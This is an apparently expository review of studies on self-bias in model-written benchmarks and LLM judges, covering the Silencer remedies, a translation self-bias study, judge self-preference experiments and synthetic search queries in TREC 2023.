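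To find out whether contamination was the reason, Yuan and colleagues used the method from *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024), which uses reference models to predict a model's score on a benchmark from its score on a comparison test. In that paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison test, which predicts 37% on the benchmark. It scores 72%, and the extra 35 points count as contamination. On Silencer's data, the method flagged DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B in mathematics. In language understanding it flagged those two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

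This is weaker confirmation than it seems. ConStat defines contamination as doing better on a benchmark than on a comparison test, relative to other models. When the comparison test is model-written, that is nearly the same as a negative bias in Silencer, so the two were bound to agree. A model could also be flagged as contaminated because it is better at competition problems than at the questions generators tend to write. Dekoninck and colleagues themselves advise interpreting results more carefully when the comparison test is a different benchmark.

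The evidence that MATH leaked into training data is stronger. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and checked whether they could complete it word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B 21.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 3.8%. None of the three completed any questions from a newer benchmark. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B both started from a Qwen2.5 model, so they were probably trained on MATH too, although Wu and colleagues did not test them.

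The leak makes the self-bias measured for individual models unreliable, but it doesn't affect the average of 0.103. The seven models' relative performances average 1 on every test, including the human benchmark, however much some of them had memorized. The average self-bias therefore equals the models' average relative performance on their own tests minus 1, and scores on the human benchmark don't affect it. In the experiments on remedies, the reference models included some that weren't generators, so the effect of the leak may not cancel exactly.

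### Silencer's remedies

The Silencer framework has one remedy for each of the three parts, and a fourth that combines the resulting tests:

- **Pooled attributes.** Silencer pools the lists of topics and other attributes that the generators draw up before writing questions, and each generator then merges the pool into a list of its own. This makes their choices of questions more alike.
- **Cross-paraphrase.** A randomly chosen generator rewords each question. It sees the correct answer while doing so, which could let hints into the wording.
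- **Label calibration.** All the generators answer each question and explain their reasoning. The question's original author reads the answers and decides on the final label.
- **Weighted ensemble.** Silencer mixes the generators' tests into one and takes more questions from those that seem less biased.

Label calibration changed the answer keys only slightly. With o3-mini as judge, the share of correct labels in mathematics rose from 87.7% to 89.2%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's key improved most, from 83.3% to 88.4%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's got slightly worse. The remaining errors may be less likely to match the generator's own mistakes.

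Pooling answers has limits because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Silencer has the model that wrote the question weigh the arguments instead of counting votes. This might work better when only one model is right, but the model that wrote the question may also be the least able to recognise a good argument.

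The weighted ensemble has to estimate which tests are biased without a human benchmark, since anyone who had a good one would have less need for a generator. It uses the combined test in its place:

1. Give every generator's test the same weight.
2. Calculate each model's weighted average relative performance across all the tests.
3. For each test, find the correlation between the models' results on that test and their weighted averages. Replace negative correlations with zero, and add a tiny constant.
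4. Scale the correlations so that they sum to 1, and use them as the new weights.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing, then draw questions from each test in proportion to its weight.

For instance, if three tests had correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 with the averages, their weights in the next round would be 43%, 38% and 19%.

Yuan and colleagues also tried weights based on each generator's estimated self-bias or on its accuracy. The reciprocal of the weights correlated most strongly with the true self-bias under the method they chose (0.861, against 0.530 and 0.343 for the alternatives). Their chosen method needs several generators to work well. In a separate experiment, the correlation was 0.453 with three generators and 0.948 with seven.

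The method gives more weight to generators that agree with each other, so it could favor the wrong ones. If five of seven generators tend to write the same kind of question, the other two will get less weight, even if their tests are closer to what people would have written.

### Mixing generators does most of the work

Yuan and colleagues tested the remedies separately and together, and added a third task, commonsense reasoning. They averaged each result over 1,000 random selections of generators and reference models, drawing the references from a pool of 16. As a result, the mathematics baseline is 0.1205, slightly higher than the 0.1032 in the original experiment.

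| Version of the test | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.1205 | 0.0802 | 0.1102 |
| With pooled attributes | 0.1179 | 0.0748 | 0.1059 |
| With cross-paraphrase | 0.1074 | 0.0759 | 0.1107 |
| With label calibration | 0.1109 | 0.0583 | 0.1021 |
| With all three | 0.1002 | 0.0517 | 0.0934 |
| All three, generators mixed equally | 0.0218 | 0.0076 | 0.0178 |
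| All three, generators mixed with weights | 0.0140 | 0.0011 | 0.0053 |

In mathematics, the three fixes to individual questions together removed 0.020 of self-bias, equal mixing removed another 0.078, and the weights removed another 0.008. Mixing also removed the most self-bias in the other two tasks. Label calibration left most of the mistakes in the answer keys uncorrected. On its own, it removed only 0.010 of self-bias in mathematics, although the key's effect was 0.092 in the separate experiment.

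Mixing questions from several generators reduces each one's advantage mostly by dilution. If five generators each write a fifth of a test, each keeps about a fifth of the advantage it would have on a test it wrote alone. These experiments used three to seven generators. If each number was equally likely, a generator's average share of the questions was 0.219. Multiplying the undiluted advantage of 0.1002 by that share gives 0.022, very close to the 0.0218 that Yuan and colleagues measured. The same calculation gives 0.011 for language understanding and 0.020 for commonsense reasoning, slightly more than they found. Mixing may reduce the advantage a little more than dilution alone would, because other generators' questions put a model at a slight disadvantage.

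Dilution makes the test fairer for the models in the pool, but an evaluated model that wrote none of the questions still competes with several models that each have an edge on part of the test. Models from the same family may also share a bias. Two of Silencer's seven generators are GPT-4o models and three are descended from Qwen, so a bias towards the Qwen family could affect three-sevenths of an equally mixed test. Silencer can't detect this because it measures each model's advantage only on its own questions.

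An average self-bias near zero doesn't guarantee a fair test, because positive and negative biases cancel. If the reference models were exactly the generators, the average on any shared test would be zero even if the test was unfair. Agreement with the human benchmark is a useful second check. In mathematics, the correlation between the models' scores on the generated test and on MATH was 0.786 at baseline, 0.837 with the three fixes, 0.922 with equal mixing and 0.939 with weights. Some of this may be agreement with a benchmark that certain models had memorized.

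The baseline correlation for language understanding was 0.682, but the earlier BenchMaker paper reported 0.967 with the same method and human benchmark. The new experiments used 50 questions per sub-task instead of 500, and changed both the generator models and the reference models. Either change could lower the correlation, which depends heavily on the spread between weak and strong models.

Mixing questions from several generators does not always work better than using a single good one. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had 13 models write questions about passages from 12 existing datasets, then compared the resulting rankings with those from the datasets' human-written questions. For multiple-choice questions, the rank correlation ranged from 0.25 with Llama 3.2 3B as generator to 0.92 with Llama 4 Maverick,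 and was 0.91 with a mix of five generators. For open-ended questions, it was 0.61 with the mix and 0.85 with Gemma 3 27B alone.

These results measure how well the rankings agree and can't show whether a generator favours itself. Llama 4 Maverick had also reworded most of the human questions so that they made sense without the passage, and had added wrong options where needed. This could have made the human questions more like its own, although Majurski and Matuszek report nearly the same results with two other models doing the rewording. A mix is less useful if one generator's questions are too easy. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on GPT-4.1 mini's questions, which were long and detailed, so adding them would do little to separate the models.

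### When people or software supply the key

If the answer key causes most of the self-bias, a generator should have little advantage when someone else supplies the key. Two studies allow a rough check.

For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading-comprehension benchmarks, CondaQA, which tests understanding of negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. One of the researchers picked out the valid questions. Three people then answered each one, and only questions on which at least two agreed were kept, so the generator had no part in the final answer key.

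By Silencer's formula, with the five evaluated models as references, GPT-4 Turbo's self-bias comes to about −0.05 on CondaQA and +0.03 on DROP. The study therefore gives no sign of a consistent advantage for the generator. The ranking on CondaQA still changed:

| Evaluated model | Human-written CondaQA | GPT-4 Turbo's version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% | 79.7% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 84.1% | 14.3 |
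| o3-mini | 72.4% | 83.1% | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 81.4% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7% | 76.3% | 5.6 |

GPT-4o went from last place to first. The three OpenAI models gained 9 points on average and the other two gained 3, which could indicate bias towards the generator's family. But on DROP, both groups gained about 21 points on average. People answered only about 400 generated questions and variants across both benchmarks, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

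The model-written versions were also easier, although researchers who compared the two often preferred the generated items for how closely they followed the guidelines. On CondaQA, GPT-4 Turbo's questions were shorter than the human-written ones, but Majurski and Matuszek found that model-written questions were longer than human ones and that the longest tended to be the easiest. So length alone can't explain why model-written questions are often easier.

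Chen and Liu (2026) went further in *SemVerBench* and removed judgment from the answer key. Each question is whether a given version of a software package satisfies a rule such as "at least 2.0 but below 3". Claude, GPT and Gemini models each wrote 60 of the 240 questions, and the rest came from official test suites. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers, computed the key with two independent programs, and kept only the questions on which both programs agreed.

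They then compared each of six models' scores on questions from its own family with its scores on questions from the other two families. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on its own family's questions, GPT-4o 8 points, GPT-5.1 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 3 points each. None of these differences was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14 points lower on Gemini's questions, the only significant difference.

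A difference in question difficulty could explain the whole pattern. If Gemini wrote harder questions than the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro would score lower on its own family's questions, and every other model would score lower on questions from other families, which would include Gemini's. Separating this from favouritism would require comparing all the models' scores on each family's questions. With 60 questions per family, the test could also miss an advantage of several points, and would be even more likely to miss one as small as Silencer's figures for wording and choice of questions.

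Some newer benchmarks restrict what the generator can write. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos of human movement, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash both as the generator and as an evaluated model. The generator only fills in fixed templates, and both the correct answers and the wrong options come from existing annotations. This should remove most of the bias that would come from a generator-written answer key. A later filter removes questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash and at least one other model can answer without the video. This might put Gemini at a slight disadvantage, because its correct guesses count toward removing a question, while some evaluated models are not used in the filter.

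### Prompts without an answer key

Open-ended requests, conversations and image prompts have no answer key, so they avoid the largest part of the self-bias that Silencer measured. If the effects of wording and choice of questions add up, the remaining bias is about 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. With reference models averaging 60%, the generator's advantage would be about 3 points in mathematics and 1 point in language understanding, and both figures could be partly noise.

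This is a reasonable starting guess, but the choice of questions could matter more for open-ended prompts. A model has much more room to favour subjects it is good at when it writes requests for advice, political questions or descriptions of pictures than when it has to write algebra problems. Silencer's tests also followed detailed task descriptions modelled on existing benchmarks, whereas many open-ended test sets are generated from a description of a sentence or two. GPT-4o's rise on CondaQA shows that a ranking can change a lot even when the generator has no control over the answer key, although it doesn't show that the generator favoured itself.

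Open-ended answers need a judge, and if the generator is also the judge, its judging could replace the answer key as the main source of self-bias.

Silencer's label calibration is useful only when a benchmark has an answer key. Pooled attributes and cross-paraphrase still apply without one, but their effect was small in every task where Yuan and colleagues tried them. The weights can be calculated from any set of scores, though a biased judge would distort them. Equal mixing needs no estimate of bias, and it would dilute a generator's advantage in topics and wording as it dilutes the effect of the key.

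## Experiments that separate the prompt writer from the judge

If a model both writes the prompts and judges the answers, either role could give it an advantage. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks*, separated the roles by running a translation test in three ways: with models writing the texts, judging the translations, or doing both. All three models did somewhat better on their own texts, even when an outside metric scored the translations. This advantage appeared when they wrote in languages they handle poorly and mostly disappeared when they wrote in English.

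### Three conditions and one formula

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 served as generators, judges and evaluated models. They translated into English from Bemba, Luo, Kurdish and Aymara, and from English into Bemba and Aymara. Xu and colleagues avoided widely used languages because the best models rate one another's translations in those languages as nearly perfect, so the scores would differ little.

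| Condition | Who writes the texts | Who scores the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing only | The model | MetricX, an outside metric |
| Judging only | People (the FLORES-200 benchmark) | The model |
| Both roles | The model | The same model |

Each condition used 200 texts per language direction. The instructions to the generator, adapted from *Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), set a topic, subtopic, style and length. By default they also required a reference translation, but neither the judges nor MetricX used it. The judges scored each translation from 1 to 6. MetricX is a Google model that predicts how many errors, weighted by severity, a human rater would find. Google trained it on human ratings in nearly 50 language pairs (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024, *MetricX-24*).

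For each text, the researchers ranked the three translations from 1 (best) to 3, and then averaged each model's ranks over the whole test. Their formula is:

self-bias = model's mean rank on its own test − average of its mean ranks on the other models' tests

Suppose GPT-4.1 has a mean rank of 1.6 on its own test, and 1.9 and 2.1 on the other two, which average 2.0. Its self-bias is 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4. Low ranks are good, so a negative number means the model does better on its own test (the opposite of Silencer's convention). In the judging-only condition, a model's "own test" is the one it judges.

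### What writing alone did

These are the averages for translation into English:

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judging only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both roles | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

When a model had both roles, it ranked itself better than the other two models ranked it in every case except Gemini on Kurdish, where the self-bias was practically zero (0.005). The effect of writing alone was smaller. A self-bias of −0.239 equals moving up one place on about one text in four, and −0.093 equals moving up one place on about one text in eleven.

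Xu and colleagues give no error bars. If the texts were independent, with 200 in each of four languages, chance would typically move these figures by about 0.035. GPT-4.1's advantage from writing is well above that. Claude's is less certain, especially because texts by one model tend to resemble each other and so carry less information than independent ones. A second table in the paper gives Gemini's figure as −0.174 instead of −0.124, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

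Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias add up and amplify each other, but their numbers fit this only for Claude. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, judging alone produced more self-bias than writing and judging together. The judging-only condition used different texts, written by people, so the two conditions aren't directly comparable. A clean test would have all three models judge the translations of all three sets of model-written texts, which would show how much of the bias comes from the writer and how much from the judge.

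### Tied scores distort the both-roles figures

Ties are another problem in the rows that involve a model as judge. On a six-point scale, two translations often get the same score, and tied translations seem to share the better rank. Without ties, the mean ranks of three models would add up to 6, but in one of the paper's tables they add up to between 5.1 and 5.3. A judge that gives many ties therefore gives every model a better rank, including itself, and the formula counts this as self-bias.

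For example, all three models ranked better on Claude's Kurdish test than on the other Kurdish tests, by 0.219 for Gemini, 0.023 for GPT-4.1 and 0.425 for Claude. The average improvement of 0.222 is a level shift, so only the remaining 0.203 of Claude's improvement favours it over the other models.

Applying the same correction to all four languages changes the both-roles figures from −0.261, −0.294 and −0.550 to about −0.26, −0.40 and −0.44. All three models still favour themselves, but Claude no longer stands out. MetricX gives decimal scores, so ties should be rare in the writing-only condition and those figures should need little correction.

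### Why the judge has to come from outside

Judges' preference for their own answers can be much larger than the effect of writing the test, and it persists in current models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers measured this preference with nearly the same formula as Xu and colleagues, but with the sign reversed, and allowed no ties. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. The figure was 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen3.8 27B.

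Here people wrote the questions and the answers stayed fixed, so only the judge changed. Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the average by only 0.09 places, and removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference. The result shows that judges disagree in favour of their own answers, but it doesn't show which judge is right, because Ansari and colleagues have not finished their check by physicians.

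Strict criteria don't solve the problem either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges yes/no questions that software could check, such as whether a program would pass a given test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass a failing program it had written as one written by an unrelated model. This may be repeated error rather than favouritism, since a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code will probably misunderstand it again when judging, but it would still distort a comparison. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference moved scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias on an instruction-following benchmark but did not remove it.

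Some earlier estimates were probably too high. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 preferred its own news summaries much more strongly than people did. People chose GPT-4's summary over GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time, and over Llama 2's 63%.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. As a control, they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from a third model. If the judge picks the third model's answer just as often, it is confused by a hard question and isn't favouring itself. This confusion accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they measured. On the news summaries, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose its own bad summary than another model's. Some real self-preference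 remained elsewhere, such as about 20 points for Qwen2.5 72B on mathematics. Most of the models in the study are old and small, so newer judges may differ.

An outside metric can be biased too. MetricX might score Gemini's translations too highly, since Google developed both, and two of MetricX's developers also co-wrote the self-bias study. But if this bias is equal on every text, the formula cancels it out. Suppose MetricX improves Gemini's mean rank by 0.2 everywhere. Gemini then gets 1.7 instead of 1.9 on its own test and 1.8 instead of 2.0 on the others, and its self-bias is −0.1 either way. The writing-only row therefore still isolates the effect of the generator when the metric is biased in this way.

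The metric could still bias the comparison if its errors depend on who wrote the text, for instance if it wrongly scores one model's unusual Bemba. This is a real risk, because *SSA-COMET* (2025) cites several studies in which automatic metrics performed poorly on under-represented African languages. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), people preferred a different system for Hausa from the one every automatic metric ranked highest. Repeating the experiment with human translators as judges would settle whether the metric is biased here. Repeating it with MetricX-25, which *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes as probably more robust across languages, would be a cheaper first step.

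### Why a model might translate its own texts better

Xu and colleagues suggest that each model has a narrow "dialect" in languages it knows poorly. It keeps reusing the same content and phrasing, even when told to write about different topics, and it is good at translating what it tends to write. They measured this with chrF, which scores how many short character sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their version, chrF@K, works as follows:

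1. Take one text by model A and calculate its chrF score against every text by model B.
2. Average the five highest scores.
3. Repeat for all of A's texts and average the results.

If A and B are the same model, the calculation does not compare any text with itself. In Bemba, for example, GPT-4.1's texts scored 37.8 against each other, 32.3 against Gemini's and 31.6 against Claude's. The table below shows how much more each model's texts resembled each other than they resembled the other models' texts.

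| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra similarity, Bemba and Aymara texts | 4.4 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Extra similarity, English texts | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Self-bias from writing only, into English | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |

Ranking the three models by how similar each one's texts are to each other in Bemba and Aymara gives the same order as ranking them by self-bias. Both the similarity and the bias are weaker in English. These results support the explanation, but two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and a model's texts can resemble each other without being any easier for that model to translate.

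Some of the similarity came from texts that repeated the same words in a loop. Xu and colleagues counted a text as repetitive if it contained at least 10 repeated four-word sequences. By this standard, 22.3% of Gemini's Bemba and Aymara texts were repetitive, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts starts with a sensible remark about mobile phones and then keeps repeating a single word. Gemini's English translation of it left out the loop and ended normally.

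Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can repair its own typical flaws. The percentages they report imply that Gemini removed the repetition from 12 of its 89 repetitive texts, GPT-4.1 from 8 and Claude from 5. A difference of a few texts out of 400 can't explain much of Gemini's self-bias. On GPT-4.1's 23 repetitive texts, GPT-4.1 did no better than the other two. Claude wrote no repetitive texts and still favoured itself strongly when it had both roles, so repetition can't be the general cause of self-bias.

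### Asking for a reference translation

A generator that has to supply a reference translation may avoid sentences it can't translate. To test this, Xu and colleagues compared texts written with a reference translation and texts written without one. They used MetricX error scores, which run from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba, text only | 8.49 | 5.33 | 4.07 |
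| Bemba, text and reference | 2.73 | 4.76 | 3.89 |
| Aymara, text only | 12.90 | 10.40 | 8.29 |
| Aymara, text and reference | 7.54 | 9.60 | 8.13 |

Translations were better in all six comparisons when the generator wrote a reference as well as the text. Xu and colleagues conclude that asking for both tailors the texts to the generator's strengths. But the gain was large only for Gemini, whose text-only set was the one with many repetitive texts. The repetition itself may have lowered that set's scores.

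Easier texts also don't necessarily favour the model that wrote them. If they did here, dropping the reference should have reduced self-bias, but it didn't. In the both-roles condition, average self-bias for Bemba and Aymara went from −0.37 to −0.40 for Gemini, from −0.26 to −0.29 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.62 to −0.63 for Claude. Asking for a reference therefore seems to shift the overall level of the scores, which matters mainly to readers who treat the scores as absolute numbers.

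### Filtering for variety

If repetitive writing causes self-bias, a more varied set of texts should reduce it. Xu and colleagues took each model's 200 texts and picked the 50 most similar to the model's other texts, the 50 least similar, and 50 at random. They then recalculated self-bias for each subset in the both-roles condition, averaging over Bemba and Aymara.

| Subset | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
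|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Least similar | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

All three models had less self-bias on their most varied texts than on their most repetitive ones, by 0.150 for Gemini, 0.085 for Claude and 0.015 for GPT-4.1. But each self-bias figure comes from only 100 texts, and by the same rough calculation as before, chance could typically move it by about 0.1, so none of these differences is convincing on its own. Gemini's may also just reflect the removal of texts stuck in a loop.

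Even if the effect is real, most of the bias remained after filtering. Some of the remaining bias is probably the judge's preference for its own translations, which more varied texts wouldn't remove. Using MetricX as the judge would have been a better test of whether variety reduces the generator's advantage.

There is better evidence that variety makes a benchmark more accurate overall. Pombal and colleagues found that adding attributes such as topic, style and the writer's background to the generator's instructions could improve the benchmark's agreement with human rankings of chat models by more than 6 percentage points.

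### Little bias when the texts are in English

Self-bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara:

| English into Bemba and Aymara | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 0.024 | 0.054 | −0.076 |
| Judging only | −0.110 | 0.049 | 0.099 |
| Both roles, Bemba | −0.145 | 0.103 | 0.138 |
| Both roles, Aymara | 0.016 | −0.092 | 0.069 |

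The numbers have mixed signs, and most are small enough to be noise. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' better command of English. In English, the three models' vocabularies were similarly varied and closer to those of human-written texts than in Bemba or Aymara.

However, reversing the translation direction also changes the language of the translations to Bemba or Aymara, and a judge that knows little Bemba may not notice the features it would like in its own English. This probably explains some of the result, because bias also fell in the judging-only condition, where people wrote all the texts and the models' command of the source language could not have affected them. The writing-only row is better evidence about the generator, though it depends on how well MetricX can score Bemba and Aymara.

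Most benchmarks use English prompts, so the study's English results matter most for them. These results suggest that a strong model writing in English gains little or nothing from having written the test. But the study covers only translation, so the results may not carry over to tasks such as open-ended chat.

### Peers are not a neutral baseline

The formula uses the other models' tests as the measure of a model's true ability, but those tests may be biased too. Suppose each model ranks 0.10 places higher on its own test than on a fair one. Ranks always add up to the same total when there are no ties, so the other two models rank 0.05 places lower on average. Every model then has a self-bias of −0.10 − 0.05 = −0.15, which is 1.5 times its real advantage. On these assumptions, GPT-4.1's self-bias of −0.239 from writing corresponds to an advantage of about 0.16 places compared with a fair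 test.

The peers could also share a bias, such as favoring the same kinds of topics. This bias would affect all three tests equally, so the formula would not detect it.

Human-written texts would have provided a better baseline. Xu and colleagues already had all three models' translations of the FLORES texts, so they needed only to score those translations with MetricX and compare each model's rank on FLORES with its rank on its own texts. They do not report this comparison, so we know that the three generators' tests do not all rank the same model first, but not which test comes closest to the ranking that human-written texts would give.

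The three generators' tests agreed much more closely on weaker models. On all three Bemba tests, Gemma 3 27B ranked first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third. The largest difference was for Qwen3, which had a mean rank of 2.56 on GPT-4.1's test and about 2.31 on the other two. Xu and colleagues conclude that model-written benchmarks remain useful for developing open models. This is reasonable, but the test was easy because the three models' mean ranks were at least 0.45 apart. A bias as large as those from writing alone would not have changed their order. The experiment also couldn't reveal self-bias, because none of the three ranked models wrote prompts or judged answers.

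### Crossing generators with judges

*Zero-shot Benchmarking* comes closer than the translation study to pairing every prompt writer with every judge. Seven models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and five sizes of Qwen2.5) each wrote a set of English chat prompts, and each judged the answers to all seven sets. The researchers compared each of the 49 resulting rankings with one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people ask a question and choose between two models' answers.

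The choice of judge affected agreement with the human ranking more than the choice of generator did. The share of model pairs in the same order as in the human ranking ranged from 68% to 79% across judges, averaged over the seven generators, but only from 73% to 77% across generators, averaged over the seven judges. Even Qwen2.5 3B, a very small model, wrote prompts that worked nearly as well as those of much larger models.

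Qwen judges often agreed better with people when a Qwen model had written the prompts. With Qwen2.5 72B as judge, for instance, agreement was 82% on its own prompts and 78% on Claude's. The researchers suggest this is because judges more often give their verdict in the required format when the prompts come from a model in their own family. Pairing a generator with a judge from the same family can therefore make the overall ranking more accurate. However, agreement between whole rankings can't show whether one model had an unfair advantage.

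## Comparisons with real queries in search and document question answering

Search studies have tested the same systems on the same documents with both model-written queries and queries from real people, a comparison missing from the translation study. Model-written queries usually change every system's score, sometimes by 30 points or more. They can also change which system looks best, even when none of the systems is related to the generator. It is still unclear whether a generator's queries favour systems built on the same model.

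### Why search provides a natural control

A search benchmark, known as a test collection, consists of documents, queries, and judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. Researchers can replace the queries and keep everything else. The "model" being evaluated is a search system, which may use a language model, for example to reorder its results.

People can judge the results of a model-written query just as they judge those of a real one. The generator then provides neither the answer key nor the judgments, which were the largest sources of bias in the studies of exam questions and translation. The comparison between the two kinds of query is still imperfect because they usually cover different topics.

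The most thoroughly studied data come from a 2023 competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes 35 "runs" (sets of results from different system configurations) from searches of 138 million passages. The real queries came from Bing users. To create the synthetic queries, the organisers took random passages and had GPT-4 discard those that made little sense out of context. They then had two models, GPT-4 and a small, older model based on Google's T5, write queries that each remaining passage would answer.

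NIST's assessors then removed queries that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages. They kept 51 of 147 real queries, 18 of 49 written by GPT-4 and 13 of 48 written by T5. The results therefore apply to model-written queries that people have screened, and many benchmarks don't include that step.

### Longer queries and higher scores

Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) analysed these 82 queries in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*. They report that the model-written queries were longer than the real ones and that systems tended to score higher on them. Both differences were clearer for queries written by GPT-4 than for those written by T5.

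GPT-4's queries averaged 10.7 words, compared with 5.8 for real queries and 5.7 for T5's. The organisers had chosen T5 queries to match the lengths of human queries from the year before, so their short length is weak evidence of how T5 writes. Craswell and colleagues found that every type of system scored lower on T5's queries than on real ones when people judged the results. Rahmani and colleagues' example of higher scores compares GPT-4's judgments with human ones, so it shows that the judge was lenient, not that the queries were easier.

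To separate these influences, they fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effects of several properties at once and gives each run its own baseline. The data had 5,740 points (82 queries × 35 runs × 2 judges, people and GPT-4). The two outcomes were NDCG, which is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top, and MAP, which is higher when all the relevant passages appear early. Both range from 0 to 1.

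| Term in the model | Effect on NDCG | Effect on MAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges instead of people | +0.207 | +0.069 |
| GPT-4 wrote the query | +0.059 | +0.030 |
| Each extra word in the query | −0.004 | +0.001 (not significant) |
| GPT-4 judges a GPT-based system | +0.018 (not significant) | +0.032 |
| GPT-4 judges a system that combines GPT and T5 | +0.003 (not significant) | −0.027 |
| GPT-4 judges results for its own query | −0.040 | +0.026 |
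| GPT-4 wrote the query and the system is GPT-based | Not in the model | Not in the model |

The second row shows that when people judge, queries written by GPT-4 raise every system's NDCG by a similar amount, about 0.06. Changing the judge has a much larger effect.

Even this figure is uncertain. The comparison group combines real queries with T5's harder ones, which makes GPT-4's queries look easier. The statistical model also gives each run its own baseline but doesn't do the same for each query, even though a query's difficulty affects all 70 of its scores. With only 18 queries by GPT-4, a few easy ones could produce the whole effect. If a query's average score typically varies by 0.2, chance would shift the difference between GPT-4's 18 queries and the other 64 by about 0.05.

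### The missing interaction term

Rahmani and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4's queries consistently favour GPT-based systems. Testing this would require the term in the last row of the table. In simplified form, the model would be:

score = baseline + a × (GPT-4 wrote the query) + b × (the system is GPT-based) + c × (both) + other terms

Here *a* is the level shift and *c* is the extra gain for GPT-based systems on GPT-4's queries. The published model estimates *a* and *b* but leaves out *c*. It does include the equivalent term for the judge, so it can test whether GPT-4 as a *judge* favours GPT-based systems. GPT-4 does favour them on MAP, but the effect on NDCG is too small to distinguish from chance. By contrast, *SynDL* (2024), which describes a larger collection, reports that GPT-based systems did not rank higher under GPT-4's judgments.

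The claim about queries therefore depends on scatter plots of each run's score on GPT-4's queries against its score on real queries. A point above the diagonal shows that the run scored higher on GPT-4's queries, but this would also happen if those queries raised every run's score. If they favoured GPT-based runs, those runs would gain more than other runs of similar strength, which is hard to judge by eye.

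Analyses of the same data reached different conclusions. Craswell and colleagues wrote that GPT-4's queries slightly overestimate GPT-based systems, but saw no clear evidence of bias. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024) reported "little to no bias" towards systems that share the generator's model. The three papers share several authors, so their conclusions probably differ because the plots are ambiguous.

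### Absolute scores and rankings

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that bias matters more for absolute scores than for comparing systems. The rank correlations fit this conclusion. Kendall's tau between the rankings from real and model-written queries, with people judging both, was 0.85, meaning that about 92% of pairs of runs were in the same order. Hatem, Mammasse and colleagues (2026), in *STCALIR*, report tau values from 0.72 to 0.91 for the 2025 analysis, or roughly 86% to 95% of pairs.

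But, as with BenchMaker's agreement with MMLU-Pro, the wide spread between systems made a high tau likely. The runs' NDCG scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.70. The ten best runs also all prompted a large language model at some stage, so if GPT-4's queries favored such runs, that would mostly widen their existing lead and barely affect tau. The conclusion therefore holds mainly for systems whose scores are far apart.

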